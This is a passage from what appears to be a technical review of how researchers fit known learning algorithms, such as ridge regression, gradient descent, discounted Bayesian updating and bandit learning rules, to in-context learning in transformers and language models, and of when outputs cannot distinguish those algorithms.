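Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, aimed to predict such weights instead of fitting each one. Their three tasks included linear regression on a fixed set of weight vectors and "balls and urns", in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next one. For balls and urns, the memorising predictor averages the training urns, weighting each by how likely it is to have produced the draws. The generalising predictor is the Bayesian histogram, which gives type k a probability of (nₖ + 1)/(n + m), where n is the number of draws, nₖ is the number of those that were type k, and m is the number of types.

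In the classification task, the network sees noisy items with labels, followed by an unlabelled, noisy version of one of them. The memorising predictor ignores the context and relies on the labels of the training items, while the generalising predictor copies the label from similar items in the context.

To place a network h between the generalising predictor G and the memorising predictor M, Wurgaft and colleagues used a relative distance:

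d_rel = (r + 1)/2, with r = (d(h,G) − d(h,M)) / d(G,M)

The score d_rel is 0 if the network's outputs equal G's and 1 if they equal M's. Suppose the outputs are a true mixture, h = pM + (1 − p)G, and d is Euclidean distance. Then h − G = p(M − G), so d(h,G) = p·d(G,M), and similarly d(h,M) = (1 − p)·d(G,M). Substituting these gives r = 2p − 1 and d_rel = p, so the score is the weight on M.

A network can score 0.5 without being an even mixture, because the score is 0.5 whenever the distances to G and M are equal, however large they are. For example, if G predicts 0 and 0 for two queries and M predicts 1 and 0, a network that predicts 0.5 and 0 is an even mixture. A network that predicts 0.5 and 3 resembles neither, but it also scores 0.5 because it is 3.04 from both. We can distinguish the two networks by adding their distances to G and M. For a true mixture the sum equals d(G,M), which is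 1 here, and for the second network it is 6.1.

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the score assumes the network lies on the line between the predictors, so they also report absolute distances. With some distance measures, the score can fall below 0 or rise above 1 when the network is off the line. Such scores occurred for regression networks early in training, which can give nearly the same answer to every query. Wurgaft and colleagues reset these scores to 0 or 1, which hides a sign that a third predictor might fit better. Even a small absolute distance can be misleading if the candidates are close together. Gibson and colleagues found networks that looked similar to two unigram strategies because both strategies gave every state nearly equal probability.

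The choice of measure also explains part of a dispute about the threshold. Raventós and colleagues concluded that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues call this false because the relative distance kept rising towards M in their own regression networks. Both observations can be correct. If d(G,M) is 1 and a network's distances from G and M fall from 0.9 and 1.1 to 0.5 and 0.6, the network has moved closer to G even though its relative distance has risen from 0.40 to 0.45. The examples from Wurgaft and colleagues, with 256 and 512 tasks, are also well below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues measured, although the networks differ. A network's capacity may affect whether it would eventually memorise above the threshold. Gibson and colleagues propose a second, higher threshold, beyond which a network cannot store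 the training chains reliably and continues to generalise indefinitely.

### Predicting the weights from loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's output as pM + (1 − p)G and treat p as a posterior probability, which training updates:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower M's average loss is than G's on the training tasks. The first term is the evidence for M, which grows during training. The second is a prior preference for simple predictors. K_M and K_G are the compressed sizes, in bits, of each predictor's code and any data it stores. M has to store every training task, so its size grows with the number of tasks, while G's stays the same.

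The three free parameters are α, which slows the growth of the evidence, β, which sets how strongly complexity counts, and γ, which scales the evidence. Suppose α is 0.5, γΔL is 0.02 and the complexity term is 6. After 10,000 steps the evidence is 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, so η is −4 and M gets a weight of 0.02. At 90,000 steps the two terms are equal, so the weight is 0.5, and by 160,000 steps it is 0.88. With few tasks the complexity term is small and memorising dominates almost immediately, but with very many tasks it may not dominate within any practical length of training.

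Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on 72 maps, each covering 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. For each map, they fitted the three parameters to 80% of the combinations of training time and task number and tested them on the other 20%. They report almost perfect predictions on both the fitted and the held-out combinations. Averaged over the maps, R² was 0.97 for regression, agreement with the network was 0.92 for classification, and the rank correlation was 0.97 for balls and urns. Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Fitting a separate weight to every condition, as Park and colleagues did, would have required over 900 parameters for many of the maps.

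The held-out conditions are a real test, but a fairly easy one, because they come from the same training runs and many probably lie between fitted conditions. The main baseline was also weak. It always predicts the average of the task distribution, and both M and G beat it easily. A harder baseline would use only M on one side of a fitted boundary and only G on the other. It would probably score well too, because one predictor accounts for nearly all of the behaviour in most of each map. Averaging M and G can add value only near the boundary.

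In three classification conditions, networks memorised small sets of items more readily than the model predicted, so Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the compressed size of G's code by five. This in effect adds a parameter for those conditions, and the model still gave M too little weight in some of them.

The model did better with a prediction it had not been built to fit, which was that the time at which a network switches from G to M should grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Training runs of up to 10 million steps on balls and urns confirmed this, although the last two switches did not come when predicted. These runs gradually lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. With a constant rate, many networks levelled off before they reached M, which the model doesn't explain.

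### Does a fitted average mean that the network contains two predictors?

A network whose outputs match pM + (1 − p)G does not necessarily compute both predictions and then average them. In the balls-and-urns task, G is itself an average. Its formula, (nₖ + 1)/(n + m), equals n/(n + m) times the observed frequency plus m/(n + m) times 1/m, the uniform prediction. With 8 types and 24 draws, the weights are 0.75 on the observed frequency and 0.25 on the uniform prediction. A program can apply the formula without computing those two predictions separately, and its outputs would be identical to those of a program that computes both and averages them.

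A single learner can also change from G to M without containing either as a component. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, study the balls-and-urns task but call the urns topics and the balls tokens. Their ideal Bayesian learner knows the number of topics but has to estimate the topics themselves from the training documents. Its prediction is exactly G's when it has no documents and becomes M's with unlimited documents. In between, it holds one set of beliefs about the topics, which gradually become more precise.

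The theory predicts how fast this happens without any fitted parameters. The learner's excess loss over M is about half the number of unknown topic probabilities, divided by the number of training tokens. For 512 topics and 32 kinds of token there are 512 × 31 = 15,872 unknowns, so after 160,000 tokens the excess is about 0.05. Trained transformers approached M at the predicted rate. Cagnetta and Christensen attribute the earlier, generalising phase to the simplicity of G, which is a linear function of the counts apart from a final rescaling. The amount of data needed to learn G doesn't depend on the number of topics, unlike the amount needed to learn M. Their account covers the same transition as Wurgaft and colleagues' account, but doesn't require estimating complexity by compression.

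Outputs can still rule out some kinds of mixing. Suppose that M and G differ by Δ and a network follows M in half of the contexts and G in the rest. The best fixed average of the two is their midpoint, which has a squared error of Δ²/4 in every context. A nearly perfect fit with fixed weights, like those of Park and colleagues, is therefore evidence that the network doesn't switch completely between strategies from one context to the next.

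Another test is whether the weight changes within a context. In Wurgaft and colleagues' model, p depends on training but is the same for every sequence. An observer who was unsure whether a task was old or new would revise p while reading the examples. In the example with training weights of 1 and 2, an observer who started with even odds would give M a weight of 0.79 after the first two points and 0.19 once each point had appeared ten times. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their model only to sequences from training tasks, where M is never badly wrong, and they name new tasks as an important next step.

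### Switching between algorithms within one network

Other researchers train networks on tasks where the best method varies by context. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) uses families of tasks in which the more complex family can explain everything the simpler one can, and finds that transformers choose the simplest sufficient family. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) constructs a transformer that selects among possible causal structures using a rule that resembles Bayesian averaging but combines the evidence differently.

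*Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) presents RouteBench, the most direct test of switching between classical estimators. It consists of regression problems with 24 inputs and 32 examples. Some problems have only a few non-zero weights, which favours the Lasso. Others have outliers, which favour Huber regression because it limits the influence of large errors. Others follow different rules in different regions, which favours nearest neighbours. Ridge regression is best for the rest. The format of the prompt does not indicate the type of problem.

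Zhang and Ma label each of the network's answers with the estimator whose prediction is closest. For a transformer with 306 million parameters, the label matched the best estimator for that type of problem 81.7% of the time. The match rate was 93.6% in the quarter of cases where the gap between the closest and second-closest estimators was largest, and 62.9% in the quarter where it was smallest. The transformer's error was 0.167, compared with 0.239 for the best single estimator, 0.219 for a fixed average of all four estimators, and 0.150 for an oracle given the type of problem.

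Like the relative distance, these labels don't measure how close the match is. An estimator can be clearly closer to the network's output than the next-best one and still be a poor match.

A fixed average is also easy to beat, so Zhang and Ma trained one whose weights depend on the context. Its error was 0.184, still higher than the transformer's. But they trained it to solve the problems, not to imitate the transformer, so its higher error shows only that the transformer solves them better. Some context-dependent average might still reproduce the transformer's outputs.

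Their other results fit gradual weighting at least as well as switching. As they increased the share of outliers, a transformer with 167 million parameters moved smoothly from ridge-like to Huber-like answers. A single Bayesian predictor that weights its answer for each problem type by that type's probability would produce this pattern, but abrupt switches at different points in different problems would also look smooth on average. Zhang and Ma also copied internal activations from one problem into another. The estimator closest to the network's answers changed to the intended one in 73.8% of cases, compared with 18.7% when the activations came from a random problem. They conclude that the network contains information that steers it between styles of solution, but explicitly do not claim that it selects one of four separate algorithms.

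## Do pretrained language models update beliefs and make choices like known learners?

Researchers have also fitted known learning rules to pretrained language models, mainly Bayesian updating for coin flips and reinforcement learning for slot-machine games. These fits are harder to interpret than the regression ones, where researchers write the training problems themselves and can work out the best possible predictor in advance, including the correct ridge penalty. Nobody can do this for a model trained on a vast collection of text. The model's predictions for a coin before it sees any flips depend on that text, so researchers also have to measure its prior.

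Tokens and wording add further complications. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that some models have one token for "heads" but need two for "tails". They combined and rescaled the token probabilities much as the density estimation study did with digits. They also phrased the request for a coin flip in 50 ways, and every model they tested favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions) gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever bias the prompt stated.

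### Coin flips and a discount on old evidence

Example flips had more effect than statements. As few as three flips improved the predictions considerably, but even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias. To describe how the models used the flips, Gupta and colleagues fitted Bayesian updating with a discount. This method keeps running counts of heads, h, and tails, t. After each flip, it multiplies both counts by a discount factor γ and adds one to the count for the side that came up. The predicted probability of heads is h/(h + t). With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and the starting counts are the prior.

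Suppose both counts start at 1, the uniform prior, and the flips are four heads followed by two tails. Without a discount, the counts end at 5 for heads and 3 for tails, so the predicted probability of heads is 0.63. With γ = 0.9 they end at 3.32 and 2.43, which gives 0.58. With γ = 0.5 they end at 0.48 and 1.52, which gives 0.24. If the tails come first, γ = 0.5 gives 0.95, while ordinary updating still gives 0.63.

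Over a long sequence, the two counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the rule retains that many flips' worth of evidence. Gupta and colleagues fitted γ to sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. The table gives their values of γ, with the evidence retained in brackets.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 (8.4 flips) | 0.47 (1.9 flips) |
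| Mistral-7B | 0.69 (3.2 flips) | 0.91 (11.2 flips) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 (2.0 flips) | 0.31 (1.4 flips) |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 (8.2 flips) | – |
| OLMoE | 0.33 (1.5 flips) | – |

Gupta and colleagues describe the fit as almost perfect in some cases, but they report the fitted values without error bars or a measure of misfit. They conclude that the models depart from Bayesian updating mainly because of poor priors, not poor updates. The fitted values are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The discount γ shrinks the prior along with the evidence from earlier flips. With γ = 0.47, less than a thousandth of the prior remains after ten flips, so a poor prior can't explain later errors. With γ = 0.31, a single tails after a long run of heads would cut the predicted probability of heads from nearly 1 to 0.31.

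That would be a drastic overreaction if the coin never changed. If the coin does change, some discounting is sensible, and a Bayesian observer who expected changes would also rely more on recent flips. A γ below 1 therefore counts specifically against the Bayesian model that assumes the coin stays the same.

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extended the approach to rolls of a biased die and numbers from a normal distribution, again with a change halfway through 100 observations. They chose γ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the rule's, and every fitted value was below 1. Their γ has a different meaning, however, because they raise the whole posterior distribution to the power γ before each update, which discounts the observed counts but leaves a uniform prior unchanged. With this definition, γ = 0.5 gives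 0.37 in the coin example instead of 0.24.

They report that the gap between a model and its best-fitting rule was typically less than 13% of the total error. The rest is the gap between the rule and the true distribution, which is bound to be large just after the change, so the percentage can be small even if the rule describes the model poorly.

### A test that needs no fitted rule

Whatever its prior, a Bayesian predictor that treats the flips as independent throws of one coin must make predictions that don't depend on the order of the flips, a condition called exchangeability. It must also have the martingale property, which means that if it generates further flips itself and adds them to its data, its prediction stays the same on average. For example, after three heads in four flips, a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 5/7, and a tail would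 lower it to 4/7, so the average prediction after the next flip is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this property to test models including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4. Each model received 50 coin flips and generated either 25 or 100 more. Over 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Over 100 flips, models left that range more often. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, all but one of the models in the main test clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

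They acknowledge that failure over a long run is weaker evidence than it may seem, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of erring at each flip has a 22% chance of erring at least once within 25 flips and a 63% chance within 100. They therefore gave more weight to short runs and to large departures.

The martingale test also can't detect the kind of discount Gupta and colleagues fitted. If their rule predicts heads with probability p = h/(h + t), its average prediction after one more self-generated flip is (γh + p)/(γ(h + t) + 1), which equals p for any discount factor γ. Yet the rule is not exchangeable, since reordering six flips moved its prediction from 0.24 to 0.95. A model can therefore pass the test while discounting heavily, and a model that fails must depart from Bayesian updating in some way other than discounting.

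Another of Falck and colleagues' checks could detect whether a model discounts old flips. With ordinary Bayesian updating, uncertainty about the coin shrinks steadily as flips accumulate, but with discounting it stops shrinking once old flips lose their weight. Uncertainty shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 than for the Bayesian reference.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models are not exactly Bayesian and measure their KL divergence from a Bayesian predictor. After 256 flips, the divergence was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14B version. When they averaged each model's predictions over different orders of the same flips, it fell to about 0.002 and 0.001 bits. Roughly nine-tenths of the divergence therefore seems to come from sensitivity to order.

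Discounting older flips would produce this pattern, because averaging over orders gives every flip the same weight. By a rough calculation, γ = 0.94 would by itself raise the prediction loss by about 0.02 bits after 256 flips, so any discount in Qwen2.5-7B must be weaker than all those in the table. This could be because the models differ or because the coin in this experiment never changed.

Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with non-Bayesian rules. After four flips, the averaged predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were 0.01 bits from the Bayesian predictor and about 0.15 bits from a rule that uses the observed frequency of heads. They were only 0.03 bits from a rule that adds one to each count before computing the frequency, but that rule is itself Bayesian, with a uniform prior. The comparison therefore shows only that the model smooths its estimates.

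They made a similar comparison for regression, giving the model a list of number pairs to continue. The candidates were OLS and a Bayesian predictor that also allows for uncertainty about the weights and so spreads its predictions more widely. With four data points, Qwen2.5-7B was not very close to either. It was 0.77 bits from the Bayesian predictor and 1.43 bits from OLS, and it was closer to the Bayesian predictor in 95% of contexts.

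*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) also applies the martingale property to the series of answers that a model generates to a question. If the property holds, the predictions converge to a limit, and the distribution of possible limits measures the model's uncertainty.

### Gradient descent on the model's own parameters

The regression studies compared a network's outputs with gradient descent on a small linear model. With a pretrained model, researchers can make a more direct comparison by training a copy on a few examples with gradient descent and comparing it with the unchanged model when the same examples are in its prompt. Dai and colleagues (2023) argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that language models implicitly perform this kind of gradient descent on the examples in their prompts.

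*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether LLaMA-7B learns from examples in its prompt by gradient descent. Prompting and training changed the model's output distribution in different ways, and their relative performance varied with the dataset and the number of examples. The two methods also differed in their sensitivity to the order of the examples. A prompted model's answers often depend on that order, but the result of one gradient descent step on all the examples together can't, because the step adds up their gradients.

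*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that untrained networks, which cannot learn from examples in a prompt, got scores comparable to those of trained networks on the similarity measures used as earlier evidence. The scores must therefore have come largely from something other than a shared learning algorithm, and they should have been compared with an untrained network's scores as a baseline.

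### Random sequences and sudden changes

A model that generates flips may follow a very different rule from one that estimates a coin's bias. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, asked GPT models to simulate a coin with a stated probability of tails, p. They compared the results with independent flips and with a "Window Average" rule based on psychological theories of how people imitate randomness:

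probability of tails = 2p − (share of tails in the last w flips)

where the result is kept between 0 and 1. If p is 0.5 and four of the last five flips were tails, the next is tails with probability 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The rule therefore avoids long runs and keeps the overall share of tails close to p.

With w = 5, the Window Average rule matched GPT-3.5's sequences better than independent flips did, but GPT-3.5 still repeated some sequences of 20 flips more often than the rule predicts. The prompt's wording also mattered. A stated probability of exactly 50% mostly produced alternating heads and tails, while 49% and 51% did not. A run of tails makes another tails less likely under the Window Average rule but more likely under the discounted rule. A single model could show both patterns, depending on whether the prompt asks it to imitate a known coin or continue a series from an unknown one.

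Bigelow and colleagues then gave the models repeating patterns such as heads, tails, tails. With little context, GPT-3.5 predicted as if the sequence were random, but after enough repetitions it switched sharply to predicting the pattern. They interpret this as Bayesian model selection, in which the network uses only the most probable hypothesis rather than averaging over several.

A sharp change alone is weak evidence for selection, because averaging can also produce one. If a hypothesis predicts every flip correctly, its odds against a fair coin double with each flip. Its probability therefore takes between six and seven flips to rise from 10% to 90%, wherever in the sequence the rise occurs. Only a jump within a flip or two would clearly favour selection.

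A later model treats such changes as gradual. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers typical of a certain personality, such as a narcissistic one. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activations. They modelled the log odds that the network adopts the personality as

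b + cm + gN^(1−α)

where b is the prior log odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and c, g and α are fitted. If b = −6, g = 1 and α = 0.5, the odds are even after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 16.

The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the network's probabilities on steering strengths left out of the fit. This is a useful test of whether steering and examples combine as predicted, but it is fairly lenient, since many of the omitted strengths lay between fitted ones and a correlation ignores any constant error or error of scale. The exponent α also departs from the simplest Bayesian model, in which evidence from independent examples grows in proportion to N and α is zero.

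*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits a similar curve to the accuracy of a language model that has to infer the structure of a graph from its context. Each hypothesis has five parameters: a prior, the strength of the evidence, its exponent, and the accuracy before and after the switch. Five parameters can fit most smooth S-shaped curves, so the fit alone is weak evidence of how the model learns. A stronger test would be to check whether more complex structures need more examples, as the proposed link between a hypothesis's prior and its complexity predicts.

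### How many flips is an estimate worth?

Newer experiments show that one fitted rule rarely describes even a single model. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters 100 flips of an unchanging coin. Small models often kept their predictions too close to 0.5, while larger models often moved theirs too far towards 0 or 1. No value of γ can explain the larger models' overshoot, because for an unchanging coin a discount makes predictions more variable but leaves them right on average. Small models also gave visibly different predictions when the flips arrived in separate messages instead of a single prompt.

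Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how strongly a model holds an estimate by adding new coin flips and recording how far the estimate moves. A Bayesian with a uniform prior who sees 64 flips and then 16 more predicts heads with probability (number of heads + 1)/82. This prediction has a slope of 64/82 on the share of heads among the old flips and 16/82 on the share among the new ones. The ratio of the slopes is 4, and multiplying it by the 16 new flips gives 64, so the old evidence is worth 64 new flips.

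They tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, presenting the same coin-flip evidence either as a list of outcomes or as a summary of the counts. A Bayesian would give both the weight of 64 flips. When asked for an estimate, the models gave the list the weight of 20 to 53 flips and the summary the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The weight also depended on how the question was worded. The 397B model gave the summary the weight of 9 flips when asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, and 25 when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

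These measurements also test the discounted rule. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next outcome, a list of 64 flips had as much influence as 17 new ones, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.96. With the γ of 0.47 that Gupta and colleagues fitted to the instruction-tuned version, the list would have almost no influence after 16 new flips. Li and colleagues put the new flips on a separate line. When they continued the original line instead, the new flips did not change the model's predictions at all. The discounted rule gives the most weight to recent flips regardless of line breaks, so no value of γ fits this result.

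The model's answers also varied with the format of the question. Its predictions for the next outcome followed the share of heads in the list with a slope of 0.74, but its stated estimate of the number of heads to expect in 100 tosses followed that share with a slope of only 0.02. A researcher would reach very different conclusions about how the model learns depending on which of these they measured.

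Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no running count and instead work out an estimate from the text each time. In line with this, three of the open models came much closer to Bayesian behaviour when they reasoned in writing before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total. They then weighted 64 flips as if they were 58 to 67, whether the flips were listed or summarised. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also weighted the flips at close to 64 in both formats, though Claude's reasoning step could not be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

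### Choices between slot machines

In a bandit task, a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown rewards. Psychologists often describe people's choices with the Rescorla–Wagner model, which keeps an expected value V for each machine and updates it after a reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α sets how far each outcome moves the value V. The probability of choosing a machine is proportional to exp(βV), and a larger β makes the choices less random.

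Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) fitted this model to an early version of Claude, v1.3, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. In each of 50 runs, Claude played 96 rounds in four casinos, each with two machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. They compared a version of the model with one learning rate to a version with separate rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected. The two-rate version had an average posterior probability of 0.93, calculated from BIC. Its learning rates were 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones. If a machine's expected value were 25 cents, a win would raise it to about 47 cents, while a loss would lower it to 22.5.

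When the prompt also revealed what the unchosen machine would have paid, the asymmetry reversed for that machine, and Claude's choices responded more strongly to bad news about it than to good news. The asymmetry disappeared in rounds where someone else made the choice. Human players in earlier experiments showed similar but weaker patterns.

The posterior probability of 0.93 only compares the two versions, and neither includes a habit of repeating earlier choices. Such a habit could look much like asymmetric learning. If wins raise a machine's value a lot and losses hardly lower it, a player will keep choosing that machine. A player who learns equally from wins and losses but tends to repeat choices will do the same. The results for unchosen machines and other people's choices could have the same explanation. The study's methods section describes no recovery test. Simulating players with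 a habit and fitting the two-rate model to their choices would show how much asymmetry a habit can create.

*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes et al., 2024) compared a larger set of learning models, which included a bias towards the first option listed and a parameter for how far a reward is valued relative to the alternatives. A player who values rewards relatively may later prefer the better machine from a poor pair to the worse machine from a rich pair, even if the second machine pays more. Several language models showed this relative-value bias. Learning models with separate learning rates, separate values of β or both ranked first in the model comparison more often than simpler ones. The higher learning rate again applied to outcomes that confirmed earlier choices.

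Sometimes a fitted parameter reaches the limit of its allowed range. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports learning rates of 0.09 to 0.22 for language models choosing between equally good options. The fitted choice parameter, equivalent to β, was between 4.998 and 5.000 in every case, effectively its ceiling. This shows that the choices were very consistent but doesn't measure how consistent. The ceiling may also distort the learning rates, because a higher learning rate widens the gap between values and can partly make up for a β that is too low.

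*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* has the most thorough check of this kind. Its choice model has one parameter, β, for random exploration and another, φ, for preferring options whose value is still uncertain. The researchers ran a recovery study on 100 simulated players, each making 300 choices among four options whose rewards changed over time. They also fitted the model to standard algorithms that it does not exactly describe. One of these, UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and the fit correctly gave it a large φ.

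β was harder to interpret. It was low for Thompson sampling, which draws a possible value for each option from its posterior distribution and picks the highest. It also fell when the researchers made an algorithm choose at random more often or increased the uncertainty bonus in UCB. A low β in a language model could therefore come from any of these strategies.

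## When can outputs not tell two algorithms apart?

Two algorithms may give the same outputs because they compute the same function, or only because nobody has tried an input on which they differ. An example by the philosopher Owen Flanagan, which *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses, involves both cases. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. After the first five outputs, it seems to return whatever number it receives. The sixth rules this out but fits the formula

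(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

because the product is zero for the first five inputs and 120 for the sixth. The programmer then explains that the program ends by adding 2n − n, not n. This makes no difference for any input, so no list of outputs could have revealed it. Flanagan was willing to accept both formulas as explanations. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* objects that they describe different sequences of internal states, and the computer goes through only one of them.

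A further problem arises within a single family of estimators, when different parameter values give the same outputs.

### Different steps, one function

Many classical statistical procedures reach the same answer by different steps. Each pair in the table gives identical outputs on every context that meets the stated condition, so no behavioural fit on those contexts can distinguish them.

| Procedure | Same outputs as | Condition |
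|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero, run until it converges | OLS | The step size is small enough |
| k iterations of Newton's method | 2ᵏ steps of gradient descent from zero | Newton's method starts from M = 2αI |
| Posterior mean with normal prior and noise | Ridge regression | λ = σ²/τ² |
| Updating an inverse one example at a time | Ridge regression | The inverse starts at I/λ |
| OLS with one artificial example per weight | Ridge regression | Each has an input of √λ for its own weight, 0 for the others, and a label of 0 |
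| Least squares averaged over random noise in the inputs | Ridge regression | λ = number of examples × noise variance |
| Weighted average of all the steps of gradient descent | Ridge regression | The averaging weights shrink by a constant factor q, and λ = (1 − q)/(2αq) |

Adding the artificial example (1, 0) to the points (1, 2) and (2, 3) raises Σx² from 5 to 6 and leaves Σxy at 8. With no intercept, OLS then gives a slope of 8/6, the same as ridge regression with λ = 1 on the original two points.

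Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, mention that least squares with noisy inputs is equivalent to ridge regression, a result they credit to Bishop (1995). If every entry of every input receives independent noise with mean zero and variance ν, the squared error on one example, averaged over the noise, is (y − w·x)² + ν‖w‖². Over n examples the extra terms add up to nν‖w‖², which is a ridge penalty with λ = nν.

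Because this penalty grows with the number of examples, a fixed amount of input noise matches a fixed λ at only one context length. For the two points above, ν = 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, which matches ridge regression with λ = 1, and both give a weight of 1.33. If each point appears ten times, the penalty rises to 10 and the weight stays at 1.33, while ridge regression with λ = 1 gives 1.57. Testing only one context length could not separate the two procedures, but testing a second would be enough.

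The last row of the table shows a case where outputs cannot distinguish ridge regression from gradient descent. With α = 0.05, gradient descent on the two points gives weights of 0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and so on. If a network averaged these in proportions of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, it would get 8/15, or about 0.533. Ridge regression with λ = 10 gives the same value. The two agree on every context for which the average converges, so the network's outputs there would fit ridge regression perfectly even though every step was a gradient step.

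### Different functions that agree on every tested context

Stopping gradient descent early also shrinks the weights, and textbooks often treat it as a substitute for ridge regression. The two can produce identical outputs on a badly chosen set of contexts, as in the earlier one-weight example.

We can compare them one direction at a time. The matrix XᵀX has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and it scales any vector along one of them by the corresponding eigenvalue s. This s is the sum of the squared components of the inputs in that direction. With a single weight, s is Σx².

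Let w* be the OLS weight along one of these directions, and write η for 2α. A step of gradient descent is then

w′ = w + ηs(w* − w)

so each step multiplies the remaining gap, w* − w, by 1 − ηs. Starting from zero, k steps leave a fraction (1 − ηs)ᵏ of the gap. Ridge regression solves (s + λ)w = sw*. The fractions of the OLS weight that the two methods recover are therefore

gradient descent: 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ

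ridge regression: s/(s + λ)

With s = 1, η = 0.2 and k = 5, gradient descent recovers a fraction 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672. Ridge regression recovers the same fraction if λ = 0.487. The next table keeps these settings and changes only s. Its last column gives the λ that ridge regression needs to match gradient descent at each eigenvalue.

| Eigenvalue s | Gradient descent, 5 steps | Ridge, λ = 0.487 | λ needed to match |
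|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.170 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.487 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.804 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.891 | 0.001 |

The two methods agree in every context whose eigenvalues are all 1, but differ in a context with eigenvalues of 1 and 4. Ill-conditioned contexts, whose eigenvalues are very unequal, are therefore the most useful for telling them apart. Changing the context length can also help, because s grows with the number of examples, but it doesn't help if the researcher fits a new λ at every length.

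Refitting λ to the eigenvalues 1 and 4 together gives about 0.41. Ridge regression then differs from gradient descent by 0.04 at eigenvalue 1 and 0.09 at eigenvalue 4. These gaps are small, so the comparison works only if the network's implied weights are accurate to within a few hundredths.

An algorithm with more free parameters can again match the network's outputs. Suppose the network uses ridge regression with λ = 0.487, and the researcher compares it with two steps of gradient descent, using η = 0.55 for one step and 0.27 for the other. The two algorithms match at both s = 1 and s = 4. They differ in a direction with s = 2, where ridge regression recovers 0.804 of the OLS weight and gradient descent gives 1.045 times that weight. As a rule of thumb, telling the algorithms apart requires contexts with more distinct eigenvalues than the alternative algorithm has free parameters.

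Random contexts usually provide plenty of variation in the eigenvalues. With 20 weights and 40 examples drawn as Garg and colleagues drew them, the largest eigenvalue is typically about 25 times the smallest. A researcher could divide the network's implied weight by the OLS weight along each direction and plot the ratio against the eigenvalue s to see which formula the curve follows. This could help settle what Akyürek and colleagues' small transformers were doing when they resembled ridge regression on noiseless data. Shorter contexts are better for this test because in very long ones the eigenvalues become nearly equal and both methods approach OLS.

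### Different parameter values, the same outputs

The discounted rule for coin flips has two kinds of parameter, the starting counts and the discount γ. After four heads in a row, starting counts of 1 for heads and 1 for tails with no discount give heads a probability of 5/6. Starting counts of 7.5 each with γ = 0.5 give exactly the same probability, because the discount has removed most of the much stronger prior, along with some of the evidence.

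A researcher who used only runs of four heads could therefore report either a weak prior without discounting or a strong prior with heavy discounting, and both would fit perfectly. After eight heads, the two settings predict heads with probability 0.90 and 0.99, respectively. After three heads and then a tail, they predict 0.67 and 0.48. Varying the length of the sequence and the order of the flips separates the two settings, but the researcher has to include early predictions because heavy discounting soon erases the starting counts.

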